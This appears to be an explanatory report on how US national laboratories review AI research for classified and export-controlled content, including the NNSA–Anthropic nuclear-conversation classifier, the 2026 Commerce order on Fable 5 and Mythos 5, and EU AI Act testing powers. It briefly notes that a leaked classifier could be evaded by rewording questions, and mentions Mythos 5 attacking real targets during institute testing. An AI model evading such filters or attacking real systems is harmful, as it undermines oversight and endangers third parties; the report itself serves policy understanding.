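A paper with no classified information can still be unfit for publication, because it may contain controlled unclassified information, which a law or rule restricts. The nuclear version, which mostly concerns how nuclear facilities are built and guarded, has its own federal regulation. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* (2022) requires officials to apply an "adverse effect test". A classifier with the right extra authority can also check for this nuclear information, but can't do the export-control review. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the nuclear weapons programme, also requires that review before staff release technical data.

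If the paper passes, the Classification Office gives it a number beginning with LA-UR, for "unlimited release". An unclassified paper with restricted contents gets an LA-CP number, for "controlled publication", and goes only to approved readers. Classified papers go through a separate system on a secure network. Sinkula's handbook and Templeton's guide, which give instructions for the release process, both have LA-UR numbers.

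The number certifies little more than that the paper is safe to release. In the standard cover notice, the laboratory states that it "does not endorse the viewpoint of a publication or guarantee its technical correctness". At NIST, by contrast, colleagues review a manuscript for technical errors before the agency releases it.

The paper goes last to the Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI), which runs the Energy Department's public database of the research it funds. The Department of Energy's *Scientific and Technical Information Management* (2026), an order approved on 5 August, requires officials to make results available "immediately", meaning as soon as practicable after publication. Results include datasets and software but not drafts. Outsiders can therefore find the released paper in the database but can't compare it with the version its author first submitted.

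The order could also affect AI research. The department uses a "risk matrix" to grade research topics by sensitivity, and a laboratory that finishes work on a restricted topic must notify the department's programme offices before publishing. The order requires only notice and has no procedure for refusing permission, but the offices fund and oversee the laboratory, so a manager would probably hesitate to publish over their objections. The order doesn't list the restricted topics, and it binds a laboratory's contractor only once officials have written it into the contract.

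### Review times and appeals

Authors can enter a deadline for their reviewers on the RASSTI form, but neither Templeton's guide nor the laboratory's help page gives a normal turnaround time. The published time limits cover only the difficult cases and appear in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the main federal regulation on nuclear secrecy.

The first limit applies when no guide covers the subject, which could easily happen with a new kind of AI work. The laboratory can't decide for itself, so it sends the paper to the Energy Department's Office of Classification. The office's director has 30 days to determine whether existing guidance classifies the information, and 90 days to rule on it if the question is new. Staff must protect the paper as at least Secret until the director decides, and by then its main comparison might be out of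 date.

An author who disagrees with a classifier's decision can first discuss it with the classifier, then go to the laboratory's Classification Office. The author can send a written challenge to the department's Office of Classification, either through NNSA or directly. The agency that receives the challenge must give a first response within 60 days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, or there is still none after 180 days, the author can appeal to the director of the Office of Classification, and then to the department's head of environment, health, safety and security. The regulation forbids retaliation for a challenge.

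These routes are open to people with access to the secret information. A university co-author without a clearance can only propose that the department declassify it, as any member of the public can. The regulation sets no deadline for the department to answer.

Most classifiers would probably err towards caution when a paper combines AI and weapons, because an author can appeal a wrongly blocked paper, but nobody can take back a weapons secret once it is on the internet. The formal rules give them no reason to be overcautious. The handbook treats marking a paper too secret as a mistake, just like marking it not secret enough, and the Department of Energy's *Identifying Classified Information* (2014) protects anyone who misjudges a paper while interpreting the guides reasonably.

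### Restricted Data and ordinary secrets

Information becomes an ordinary secret only when an official decides to classify it, normally until a set date, and only if the government owns, produces or controls it. Restricted Data, defined by the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, works differently. It covers "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Such information is often called "born secret" because officials presume it is secret from the start, until the director of the Office of Classification decides otherwise. It has no automatic release date.

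Read literally, the definition would cover most of what engineers know about civilian power stations, but the department presumes that basic science, civilian power reactors and general descriptions of how plants produce nuclear material are unclassified. That presumption doesn't extend to the technology for enriching uranium. Before classifying something new, the director must consider how widely known it already is, whether publishing it would benefit the public, and how it might help an adversary or a terrorist. If there is significant doubt, the director can't classify it.

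The regulation sets stricter rules for classifying private work. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may classify information that someone outside government produced without a government contract. The decision must be in writing, and the department must announce it in the Federal Register, though the announcement doesn't have to reveal what the information was.

### The Progressive case

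Only one well-known court case has tested how far the Restricted Data rules apply to private work. In 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with no security clearance, wrote an article on how a hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin. He used published sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The magazine sent the draft to the Energy Department to check its accuracy. The department replied that the draft contained Restricted Data, and the government sued to stop publication.

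In March 1979 a federal judge, Robert Warren, issued a preliminary injunction against the magazine. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide to building a bomb, but thought it could help a country that already had the means to build one do so faster. Morland's side argued that anyone could have assembled the same account from public material. The government replied, in effect, that the assembled account could be secret even if its parts were not.

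That September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, which contained much of the same information as the article. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. The appeals court had heard arguments but never decided whether the Act can stop a private citizen from publishing what he worked out from open sources.

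The injunction is therefore a weak precedent, although it shows that a judge may be willing to stop publication of an article about a nuclear weapon. The lawsuit also damaged the secret it was meant to protect, because it revealed that the government considered Morland's account close enough to the truth to worry about.

The case matters much more to AI companies and independent researchers than to laboratory scientists, who accept review as a condition of their jobs. The companies and independent researchers have not agreed to review, and their models can work through public sources far faster than Morland could.

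### What changes when the subject is an AI model

Under the federal regulation, a large collection of unclassified facts can become classified if its "selection, arrangement, or completeness" adds enough value. Officials call this classification by compilation. For example, a laboratory might gather thousands of public nuclear documents to train a model, remove errors and duplicates, and label the documents by subject. The resulting set could save a weapons programme a lot of work. If no classification guide covers a collection, only the director of the Office of Classification can decide whether to classify it.

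A language model makes compilations on request, and nobody reviews them before the user reads them. The rules assume that someone other than the writer checks a document before it is released. A laboratory can check a paper about a model this way, but it can't check every answer the model will give.

The same difficulty affects a model's weights. The regulation treats anything in electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information as classified. A model trained on secret reports could do both, since researchers have shown that models can repeat passages of their training text. A human classifier can't read the weights and compare them with a classification guide. Testers can question the model, but if it reveals nothing, they may have asked the wrong questions. The regulation's definitions, which date from 2018, don't mention trained models. The safe course for a laboratory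 is to treat the model as classified at the same level as the most sensitive document in its training data. The laboratory might still be able to publish a paper on the model's design or training speed, but it could not release the weights.

Even a model that was never given classified information could in principle produce Restricted Data, because the definition depends on the subject of the information and not on its source. A laboratory scientist who obtained such output in the course of her work would have to protect it and send it for review. If a private user obtained the same output at home, its status would be less clear. It might match a secret the government already holds, which an unauthorised disclosure would not declassify. If it was new, the rule on private work suggests that the Secretary or Deputy Secretary would have to sign a decision about it, which would be impossible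 to do for every conversation a popular chatbot has in a day.

Most such answers are probably wrong or already well known, but laboratory staff can't say so because of the department's "no comment" policy. People with access to Restricted Data may not confirm the technical accuracy of suspected secrets in open literature, because that would show an adversary which claims to believe.

That policy makes it awkward to publish a benchmark. Scoring a model on weapons questions means marking each answer right or wrong, and if cleared scientists do the marking, publishing the answer key would officially confirm dozens of facts. Even without the answers, an outsider who read 100 of the questions would learn which problems weapons designers think are worth asking about.

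### The nuclear filter built with Anthropic

NNSA and Anthropic were limited in what they could share when they built a filter to detect worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. Much of what NNSA knew about recognizing worrying questions was secret, and Anthropic had promised privacy to the users whose conversations it held. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains how they worked around these limits.

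NNSA staff had spent about a year, from April 2024, testing Claude models in a secure environment. They then listed signs that distinguish a conversation about building weapons from one about energy, medicine or policy, at a classification level that let them share the list with Anthropic. The company turned it into an AI classifier that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email. To test the classifier, Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate artificial ones (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). NNSA checked whether the labels were correct, and the two sides repeated the cycle to improve the classifier.

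In this test the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries, raised no false alarms, and classified 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Since every error was a missed weapons query, these figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were weapons queries. If there were about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A filter that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless nuclear questions would still have about a 9% chance of flagging none of the 80.

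Almost all real conversations about nuclear weapons are harmless. If ten out of 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects were worrying, a filter with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would catch nine or ten of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless ones. The filter's usefulness therefore depends much more on its false-alarm rate than on its detection rate, but the false-alarm rate is the figure the test measured least well.

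Anthropic's experience using the classifier was consistent with this. *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (Axios, 21 August 2025) reported that the company had begun running it on a limited amount of Claude traffic. The classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, but a second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. Both results are encouraging, but Anthropic gave no error rates for real traffic.

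The company published the method and the headline results, and promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar filters. It did not publish NNSA's list, the test prompts, the classifier itself or what the year of testing had shown about Claude's knowledge of weapons. The list would have revealed what NNSA looks for, and anyone with a copy of the classifier could have reworded a question until it passed. The reason for withholding the number of false alarms in real use is less clear. That figure would help other companies, as well as cyber or nuclear researchers who want to know how often their legitimate questions get flagged, and would give attackers very little.

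The arrangement still let NNSA put some of its knowledge to use outside the government without publishing any of it. The drawback is that outsiders have to trust two organisations that both wanted the project to succeed.

### An invented paper: scoring models on nuclear questions

Suppose two Los Alamos scientists test five commercial models on 200 questions. Half concern reactors, medical isotopes and arms-control history. Cleared colleagues wrote the other half, which concern weapons, and graded the models' answers. The scientists want to present the results at an open AI conference.

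Their classifier would probably send the weapons half of the paper directly to the Classification Office. If no classification guide covered scores for AI models, the 90-day procedure could begin. The table shows the likely outcome for each part under the published rules.

| Part of the paper | Could it appear? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test method, settings and number of questions | Yes | Reveals nothing about weapons |
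| Reactor, medical and historical questions, with answers and scores | Yes, after a check | Officials presume that most of this is open |
| How often each model refused a weapons question | Probably | Describes the safeguards and confirms no facts |
| One overall accuracy score on the weapons questions | Uncertain | Shows that experts judged some answers correct, but not which |
| Accuracy on each weapons topic | Probably not | Shows where a model's answers can be trusted |
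| The weapons questions | No, except perhaps a few harmless examples | Show what experts consider important |
| The answer key and the models' answers | No | Confirm particular facts |

The refusal rate is the most useful weapons result the laboratory could hope to publish. CAISI used a similar method for dangerous biology in its GLM-5.2 report. The laboratory's paper would have the same weakness, because its authors would know which models answered accurately but couldn't tell readers.

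The authors could put the rest in a classified addendum, which the regulation recommends when doing so would let the public see more of a document. Officials with clearances would then get the full scores, and the conference would get a shorter paper that still made sense. The authors couldn't spread the material over several papers, with the questions in one and the scores in another, because Los Alamos forbids staff to divide a secret into parts that each look unclassified.

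Some of the remaining decisions don't involve classification. The models' developers may have given access on condition that they see the results first. If one model rarely refused weapons questions, the authors should probably warn its developer before naming it. The conference's reviewers might also reject the paper if they can't inspect its most interesting data.

A university team with no clearances could attempt the same study using only public sources, and no laboratory would review it. The federal regulation would still formally apply, because it requires anyone who produces material that might contain Restricted Data to have the Energy Department review it before release. Most computer scientists probably don't know this. If the team published its weapons questions and answers without that review, the government would have to either go to court and face the question the *Progressive*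 case left open, or say nothing to avoid confirming which answers were right.

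## Export-control review and foreign researchers at the laboratories

A paper that contains no secrets can still describe technology that US law bars some foreigners from receiving. An export-control reviewer at a national laboratory checks for this before release, but the rules have most of their effect earlier, by influencing who works on an AI project. Explaining controlled technology to a foreign colleague at the same laboratory can legally count as exporting it.

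### Three sets of rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian goods, software and technology that could also have military uses. BIS keeps a list of sensitive items. Items that fall under the regulations but aren't on the list are labelled EAR99, and exporters can usually send them to most countries without a licence. If any export law applies to a laboratory's AI research, it is usually these regulations.

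The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover weapons and related technical data. According to Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Overview* (2020), nearly every export of a listed item needs a licence, and the department generally refuses applications for countries under a US arms embargo. The regulations also restrict teaching a foreigner how to design a listed weapon, even if the instruction is only spoken. An AI model that steers a missile would fall under these rules.

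The Energy Department has its own regulation, 10 CFR Part 810, on technology for producing plutonium and enriched uranium. Americans may share most civilian reactor technology with approved countries, but need the Secretary of Energy's specific permission to share it with other countries. A model trained on unpublished reactor designs could fall under Part 810.

The regimes also differ in how they determine a foreigner's nationality. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that Commerce looks at the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, while the State Department's arms rules count every citizenship the person has ever held. An Iranian-born engineer who became a Canadian citizen is therefore Canadian to Commerce, but both Iranian and Canadian to the State Department. Neither department treats US permanent residents as foreign.

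### Exports that never leave the building

BIS's *Part 734*, which defines the scope of the Commerce Department's export rules, calls the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States a "deemed export". A release can happen through a conversation, an email or the inspection of an item that reveals the technology. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, a guide from the Stanford-run national laboratory, adds hands-on training with controlled equipment. The definition excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs directly, so a foreign researcher can often run a program whose source code she is not allowed to read.

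A reviewer who follows the Commerce rules has six questions to answer, roughly in this order.

| Question | What the reviewer checks | Typical answer for AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Is it technology or source code? | Whether the information helps someone develop, make or use a product | A model's test score is usually neither |
| Is it controlled? | Which regime applies, then that regime's list | Most general machine-learning methods aren't listed |
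| Is it already published? | Whether anyone can get it without restriction | Public datasets and open-weight models usually need no further check |
| Is it fundamental research? | Whether the authors intend to publish and are free to | Yes, for most open laboratory science |
| Who will see it? | Each person's citizenship or permanent residence | Includes visitors and people who log in remotely |
| Does that person need a licence? | The reason for the control and the person's country | Often no |

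Most evaluation findings should fall outside export controls. For example, a report that a model solved 31 of 40 hacking tasks doesn't explain how to build a controlled product. A working attack could be controlled, because the Commerce Control List covers technology for developing "intrusion software". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made an exception for disclosing vulnerabilities to the people who need to fix them, so the rule shouldn't stop a tester from warning a developer.

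Commerce's export controls place fairly weak limits on papers because, under the published-information rule, unclassified technology is generally no longer subject to the regulations once anyone can get it freely. An author may also send a manuscript to foreign reviewers if she intends to publish it. The laboratory can still refuse to release the paper under its own procedures, and the arms export rules generally require government approval before technical data becomes public. Commerce's controls matter more for material the laboratory never intends to publish, such as internal data, unfinished code and some model weights.

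### The exemption for fundamental research

National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan signed in September 1985, is still the basic federal policy on open science. Under it, the results of federally funded fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should classify results it needs to control. The directive makes an exception for restrictions in other laws, including export law, so a researcher can't rely on it alone.

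The Commerce rules also exclude technology that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. BIS defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and for which the researchers "have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons".

Every paper from a national laboratory goes through a review that can block its publication. If that review counted as a restriction, no laboratory research would qualify for the fundamental-research exclusion from export controls, and foreign staff might need licences to take part in any project on a controlled subject.

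Under section 734.8 of the BIS export rules, results from scientists at a federal agency or federally funded research centre still count as "intended to be published" if they are reviewed within a suitable system that the agency or centre set up to control the release of information. Almost all the Energy Department's laboratories are federally funded research centres, so a project at Los Alamos or Oak Ridge keeps the exemption when it goes through ordinary release review.

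A project can lose the exemption if the government places specific restrictions on it. BIS gives three examples: a government right to refuse publication, limits on showing unpublished results to foreigners, and limits on foreigners taking part. The project regains the exemption only after it has satisfied these controls and the researchers are free to publish. By then the work is usually over, so foreign team members may have needed licences throughout.

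If a laboratory project on a listed subject includes a Chinese citizen and a German citizen, and the sponsor bars Chinese citizens, the whole project loses the exemption until the sponsor's controls are satisfied. The German researcher may then need a licence too, although nobody objected to her.

The boundary between a laboratory's ordinary review and a sponsor's special controls isn't sharp, because a sponsor could route its own veto through the laboratory's usual review, and lawyers could disagree about which rule then applies. A requirement only to notify the government, like the one in the Energy Department's August 2026 order on scientific information, should not count as a special control.

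University partners are more exposed to export controls, because the protection for laboratory reviews covers only scientists working for the laboratory. The University of California tells its researchers that a sponsor may check a paper for patentable inventions or for the sponsor's own secrets. If the sponsor will also consider whether to withhold the results, the research no longer counts as fundamental. A professor who signs a laboratory subcontract that allows this kind of review may not realise that it affects which of her students can join the project.

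The rules used to be less strict. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Government-sponsored research covered by contract controls* (2010), researchers lost the exemption only for exports that broke the agreed controls. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) also included an answer to a question from a scientist whose Energy Department grant required clearance before publication. Under that answer, the paper was not subject to the Commerce rules, though publishing it without clearance could bring penalties under other laws. BIS rewrote this part in 2016, and the answer is no longer in it.

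The arms export rules are stricter for laboratories because their exemption for fundamental research covers accredited American universities, not national laboratories. A laboratory working on a listed weapon technology would normally have to restrict foreign colleagues' access to the work until the government approved the results for release.

### An invented case: a model for carbon fibre

Suppose Oak Ridge hires Meera, an Indian citizen, as a postdoctoral researcher. She will fine-tune an open-weight language model (train it further on specialised text) so that engineers can ask it how to make carbon fibre. The laboratory has collected 5,000 published papers and 300 internal reports for the training. Some of the internal reports describe how to make very strong fibres, a technology on the export-control list because the fibres are useful in missiles and uranium centrifuges.

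The open-weight model and the papers are already public, so Meera can use them freely. The internal reports are technology, and the reviewer finds that 40 of them are controlled. The fundamental-research exemption doesn't apply to these 40 because it covers the results of research, and the regulation explicitly excludes controlled technology released to a researcher so that she can do the research.

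Meera's most recent citizenship is Indian, so giving her the 40 reports would be a deemed export to India. If the control applies to India and there is no exception, the laboratory needs a licence. It could apply for one and wait, or take the 40 reports out.

If an American colleague fine-tuned the model on all 300 reports and then gave it to Meera, she could still receive controlled technology. For example, she might ask about furnace temperatures and get an answer that repeats a figure from a controlled report. As with a model trained on classified reports, testing couldn't rule this out. The safest course is to train two models and let Meera work only on the one trained without the controlled reports.

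If she herself discovers a better way to fine-tune models and the team intends to publish it, the method is fundamental research and probably isn't on any control list either. If the laboratory decides to keep the second model private, its weights become subject to the Commerce rules, because the fundamental research exemption ends once researchers decide to restrict their results. Colleagues abroad may then need a licence, depending on what the weights could reveal.

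Suppose the sponsor adds a clause allowing it to refuse publication. Meera can continue working on her new method because it is still unlisted. But if the project also produces a new process for making strong fibre, she may need a licence to see her own team's results before the sponsor clears them. Losing the exemption restricts work on controlled subjects but is harmless for most AI methods. A contract officer who added the clause as a routine precaution would probably not have considered this.

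### The rules on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports of advanced chips. The rule also created the first specific control on model weights, listed as 4E091, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The control covered the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a level that only the largest developers' models had approached, but exempted published weights. The rule took effect on 13 January, but exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to GAO.

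On 13 May, two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The law firm Baker McKenzie pointed out that the text of the regulation would stay the same until Commerce published a formal notice. According to Pillsbury, another law firm, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO in November 2025 to decide whether the press release announcing the decision was itself a rule. Pillsbury wrote that companies had to make their own judgments about the risk.

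According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS had not formally rescinded the rule by mid-2026 but planned to do so by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. It isn't clear that BIS met that date. It is safer to say that the weights control was still formally in force in the summer of 2026 but nobody was enforcing it, although some commentators already describe the rule as rescinded.

The control would rarely have affected a laboratory's own models, because few if any are large enough. It might have affected a laboratory that held a copy of a developer's model weights for secret testing, but a cautious laboratory would have kept foreign staff away from the weights anyway, because of the developer's terms and the ordinary rules on releasing technology.

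### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export law to two Anthropic models without relying on the weights control. Its letter, which followed the Amazon researchers' report on Fable 5's safeguards, required Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether abroad or in the United States. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and it shut the models down for everyone.

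The letter was an "is informed" notice, which Commerce uses to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip exports to China, according to Just Security. The Bloomberg Law article *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described using one to control access to a chatbot as an unprecedented use of export law.

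Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the legal basis for the Commerce Department's order was weak in several places. Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the order to foreigners of every nationality and didn't explain what the military-intelligence use was. Commerce also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology. Neither the regulation nor the law establishes that using a model counts as exporting it.

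The central dispute was whether a chatbot conversation counts as a release of technology. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer but never sees the weights or the source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology isn't a release. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers, which is called distillation. But the deemed-export rule already excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes turn it back into source code. It is hard to see why distillation would make every chatbot conversation a release if that possibility doesn't make object code one.

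Commerce's best argument may be one that it didn't make in the letter. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested that a particular answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled product. That would have justified restricting some answers, such as Meera's furnace temperature, but not banning two whole models. According to Gizmodo, the former Commerce adviser Alasdair Phillips-Robins thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not cover chatbot access at all.

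The government never published the letter, which became public when Bloomberg obtained it four days later. On 18 June members of the House wrote to ask Commerce for its legal basis, its criteria for granting a licence and the name of the person who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). A software company sued on 23 June. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, later told Congress that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and didn't need to (S&P Global, 2026).

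On 26 June Commerce eased the order by letting a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026). This covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). On 30 June, after 18 days of restrictions, Commerce withdrew the licence requirement for both models, including for deemed exports (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The withdrawal probably removed much of the reason for the lawsuit, so the courts may never decide whether access to a model is an export.

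### What the order meant for testers and laboratories

Anthropic listed UK AISI among the organisations that tested Fable's safeguards before its launch. Most of the institute's staff are presumably British citizens working in London, so the order's wording would have covered them. Neither government appears to have said whether they kept their access, and Anthropic didn't mention it in its 12 June statement. The institute was running Mythos 5 by late July, when the model attacked real targets during the institute's tests, so any interruption was fairly short.

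The precedent matters more than the interruption, because if access to a model is an export, a foreign institute needs a licence to test an American model whenever Commerce chooses to require one. Export licences can carry conditions, so Commerce could in theory also limit what the institute publishes about the model. British officials already saw Anthropic's refusal to share Mythos 5.1 in September as protectionism, and the June order gave them reason to worry that the next refusal would come from the US government.

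Little is publicly known about the order's effect on US laboratories. Any that used Fable 5 lost access along with everyone else. Reddie described the organisations on the 26 June list as major US firms and government agencies, so it is unclear whether laboratories were among them.

The order created problems for employers with foreign staff beyond the chatbot itself. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies that internal tools might pass a foreign employee's request to a controlled model without anyone noticing. A laboratory that runs an assistant for all its scientists would have the same problem, and would need to know which model answers each request and the nationality of the person making it.

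### Who may enter a laboratory

The Energy Department has separate rules on foreign visitors, which may apply even if no technology is controlled. Under a departmental order revised in January 2021, an unclassified visit or longer assignment needs a named host at the laboratory and a record in a central database. Specialists review each request for security, counterintelligence and export-control concerns before an official approves it. The checks are stricter for people from countries on the department's "sensitive" list, and for sensitive subjects.

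Countries on the list can be allies, and their citizens aren't banned. The department added South Korea, a close ally, effective April 2025, and South Korean scientists could still work at the laboratories after additional review. But even a few months' wait for approval can be a good reason for a young researcher with a two-year contract to go elsewhere.

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, Congress barred citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia) and the weapons production plants. The ban took effect on 15 April 2025, and the Department of Energy can waive it for an individual. Los Alamos scientists can in principle still publish an AI paper with a professor who is a Chinese citizen, but she would need a waiver to work on it in the laboratory's non-public areas.

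Supporters of the ban could cite members of the Senate Intelligence Committee, who reported that the national laboratories gave access to about 40,000 foreign citizens in fiscal 2023, more than 8,000 of them from China and Russia. That total covers all the laboratories, and many of those people used open research facilities such as X-ray sources, so it doesn't show how many came near sensitive work.

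A researcher can also meet one kind of rule but not the other. A Chinese citizen wouldn't need a Commerce licence to work on unlisted, publishable AI research, but the entry ban would still keep her out of Los Alamos. Conversely, a German visitor with an approved assignment might still need an export licence for a controlled dataset, because approval of the visit doesn't include one.

### The terms of the Genesis Mission

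In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to train AI models on the government's scientific data and let researchers use them with the laboratories' supercomputers. His executive order opened the platform to universities and companies, and requires the department to set strict data-access and security rules for them. Outside partners must comply with classification, privacy and export-control law, and the department must vet users to "the highest standards".

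The order does not ban foreign users outright, and it told officials to look for opportunities for international scientific cooperation. Decisions on individual foreigners therefore depend on the vetting rules and on each partnership agreement. If an agreement gives the department a right to refuse publication, the work can lose the research exemption, and foreign members of a university team may need licences for controlled subjects until the department clears the results.

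The platform combines the two hardest problems in this area, because its models learn from datasets that may include controlled technology and many people will use them remotely. Under the usual interpretation, a foreign user needs a licence only if a model's answer reveals controlled technology. If Commerce revived its June theory, it could require foreign users to have a licence just to use the model. A clear rule from BIS would help the Genesis laboratories more than another round of private letters.

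### Audits, and the cost to research

Auditors have criticised the deemed-export system for more than 20 years, mostly for missing cases it should catch. In 2004 the Commerce Department's inspector general warned that the controls might not stop foreigners in the United States from acquiring sensitive technology. In 2011 GAO found that Commerce wasn't making good use of immigration data that could have identified foreigners who needed licences. The system relies heavily on employers to recognise when a conversation needs a licence, and an employer who doesn't know the rule won't apply for one.

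The Energy Department's inspector general told Congress in 2024 that Idaho National Laboratory had dismissed a contractor's employee who tried to board a flight to South Korea with the laboratory's export-controlled reactor design software. The case is good evidence that the risk is real, but stricter rules on who may join a publishable AI project wouldn't have stopped the employee, who was a trusted insider.

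The drawbacks are harder to measure. After the 2004 audit, Commerce considered basing licence requirements on a person's country of birth and requiring licences for more kinds of equipment use. Universities objected strongly, and Commerce dropped both proposals in 2006. In 2007, an advisory committee appointed by the department concluded that the deemed-export system no longer served its purpose and that the government should replace it with a simpler one covering fewer technologies. The basic system is still in place.

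Some evidence comes from a related policy. In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (2024), Jia, Roberts and colleagues studied American biomedical scientists after the National Institutes of Health began investigating foreign ties in 2018. Those who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than similar scientists whose collaborators were elsewhere. Export review probably has a smaller effect, because a licence form is less frightening than an investigation that can end a career.

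No comparable study seems to exist for AI research at the national laboratories. The most important harm would be hard to find in any publication record, because it consists of researchers who never applied and projects that managers staffed only with Americans to avoid the paperwork. The Energy Department could publish yearly totals of foreign assignments requested, approved and refused, with the median wait and the number of waivers at the weapons sites. Those figures wouldn't identify anyone or reveal any technology, and outsiders could use them to begin comparing the harm with the cases that auditors have found.

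## Publication rules in the European Union and among other institutes

Anthropic could keep Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI in September 2026 because no British law required it to hand the model over. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, by contrast lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose AI model and fine a developer that refuses. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

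Officials at the EU AI Office don't need a developer's goodwill to get access to its next model, so they have less reason to soften an unwelcome finding. But they have a legal duty to protect what they learn, and the law is much vaguer about what they should tell the public.

### The power to test a model

The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for an evaluation. Officials can test whether a developer is complying with the AI Act if its documents don't settle the question, and they can investigate a "systemic risk" from one of the most advanced models. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyberattacks, chemical or nuclear incidents and loss of control over an AI system among systemic risks. The AI Office has to consult a board of member states before an evaluation.

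The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lets officials ask for a model's weights, its source code, access to the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change its state while it runs. They can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have. They can also tell the developer to switch off any logging that would record their tests, to the extent needed to protect the tests' integrity and confidentiality. This is an advantage over voluntary testing, in which institutes usually have to trust the company with their secret questions.

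The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the test. It has to consider whether they had contracts with any developer in the previous 12 months, but such contracts don't automatically exclude them. The developer can also object that an expert isn't independent. These rules could be awkward because the most experienced testers have usually worked with developers. For example, Adam Gleave, whose nonprofit FAR.AI tests models for many of them, sits on the Scientific Panel of 60 experts that advises the AI Office.

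If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists a maximum fine of 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which can apply to refusing access to a model.

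The biggest uncertainty is whether these powers cover models that a developer is still testing. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing. The Commission can reply that developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, which would make little sense if the Act didn't apply before release. But having to notify the Commission doesn't necessarily mean having to give it access. If the lawyers are right, UK AISI gets voluntary access to models at a stage when the Commission can't demand access.

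### What officials must keep secret

Article 78 of the EU AI Act sets out a duty of confidentiality. *Recital 167*, part of the Act's introductory text, states that everyone who applies the Act should respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain and protect trade secrets, intellectual property, national security, classified information and the integrity of legal proceedings. Officials could therefore withhold a finding that contains no trade secret, for example because publishing it early might prejudice a case.

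Outside experts must promise to keep sensitive information confidential and maintain approved security. The European Commission says that each member of the Scientific Panel has also signed a declaration of confidentiality. So an independent researcher who tests a model for the Commission will probably be less free to write about it than one who buys access to the same model.

The implementing regulation sets out a fuller procedure once the Commission has formally opened proceedings that could lead to a fine. Officials can require a company to justify its claim to secrecy for each document, or part of one, and to supply a redacted version that others may read. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

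The Commission can disclose even a genuine business secret if there is an "overriding interest" in disclosure. It first tells the company what it intends to disclose and gives it a week to object. If the company objects, the Commission can issue a reasoned decision and disclose the information at least a week later. Under these rules, the process could take little more than two weeks, although the company might ask the EU courts to stop it.

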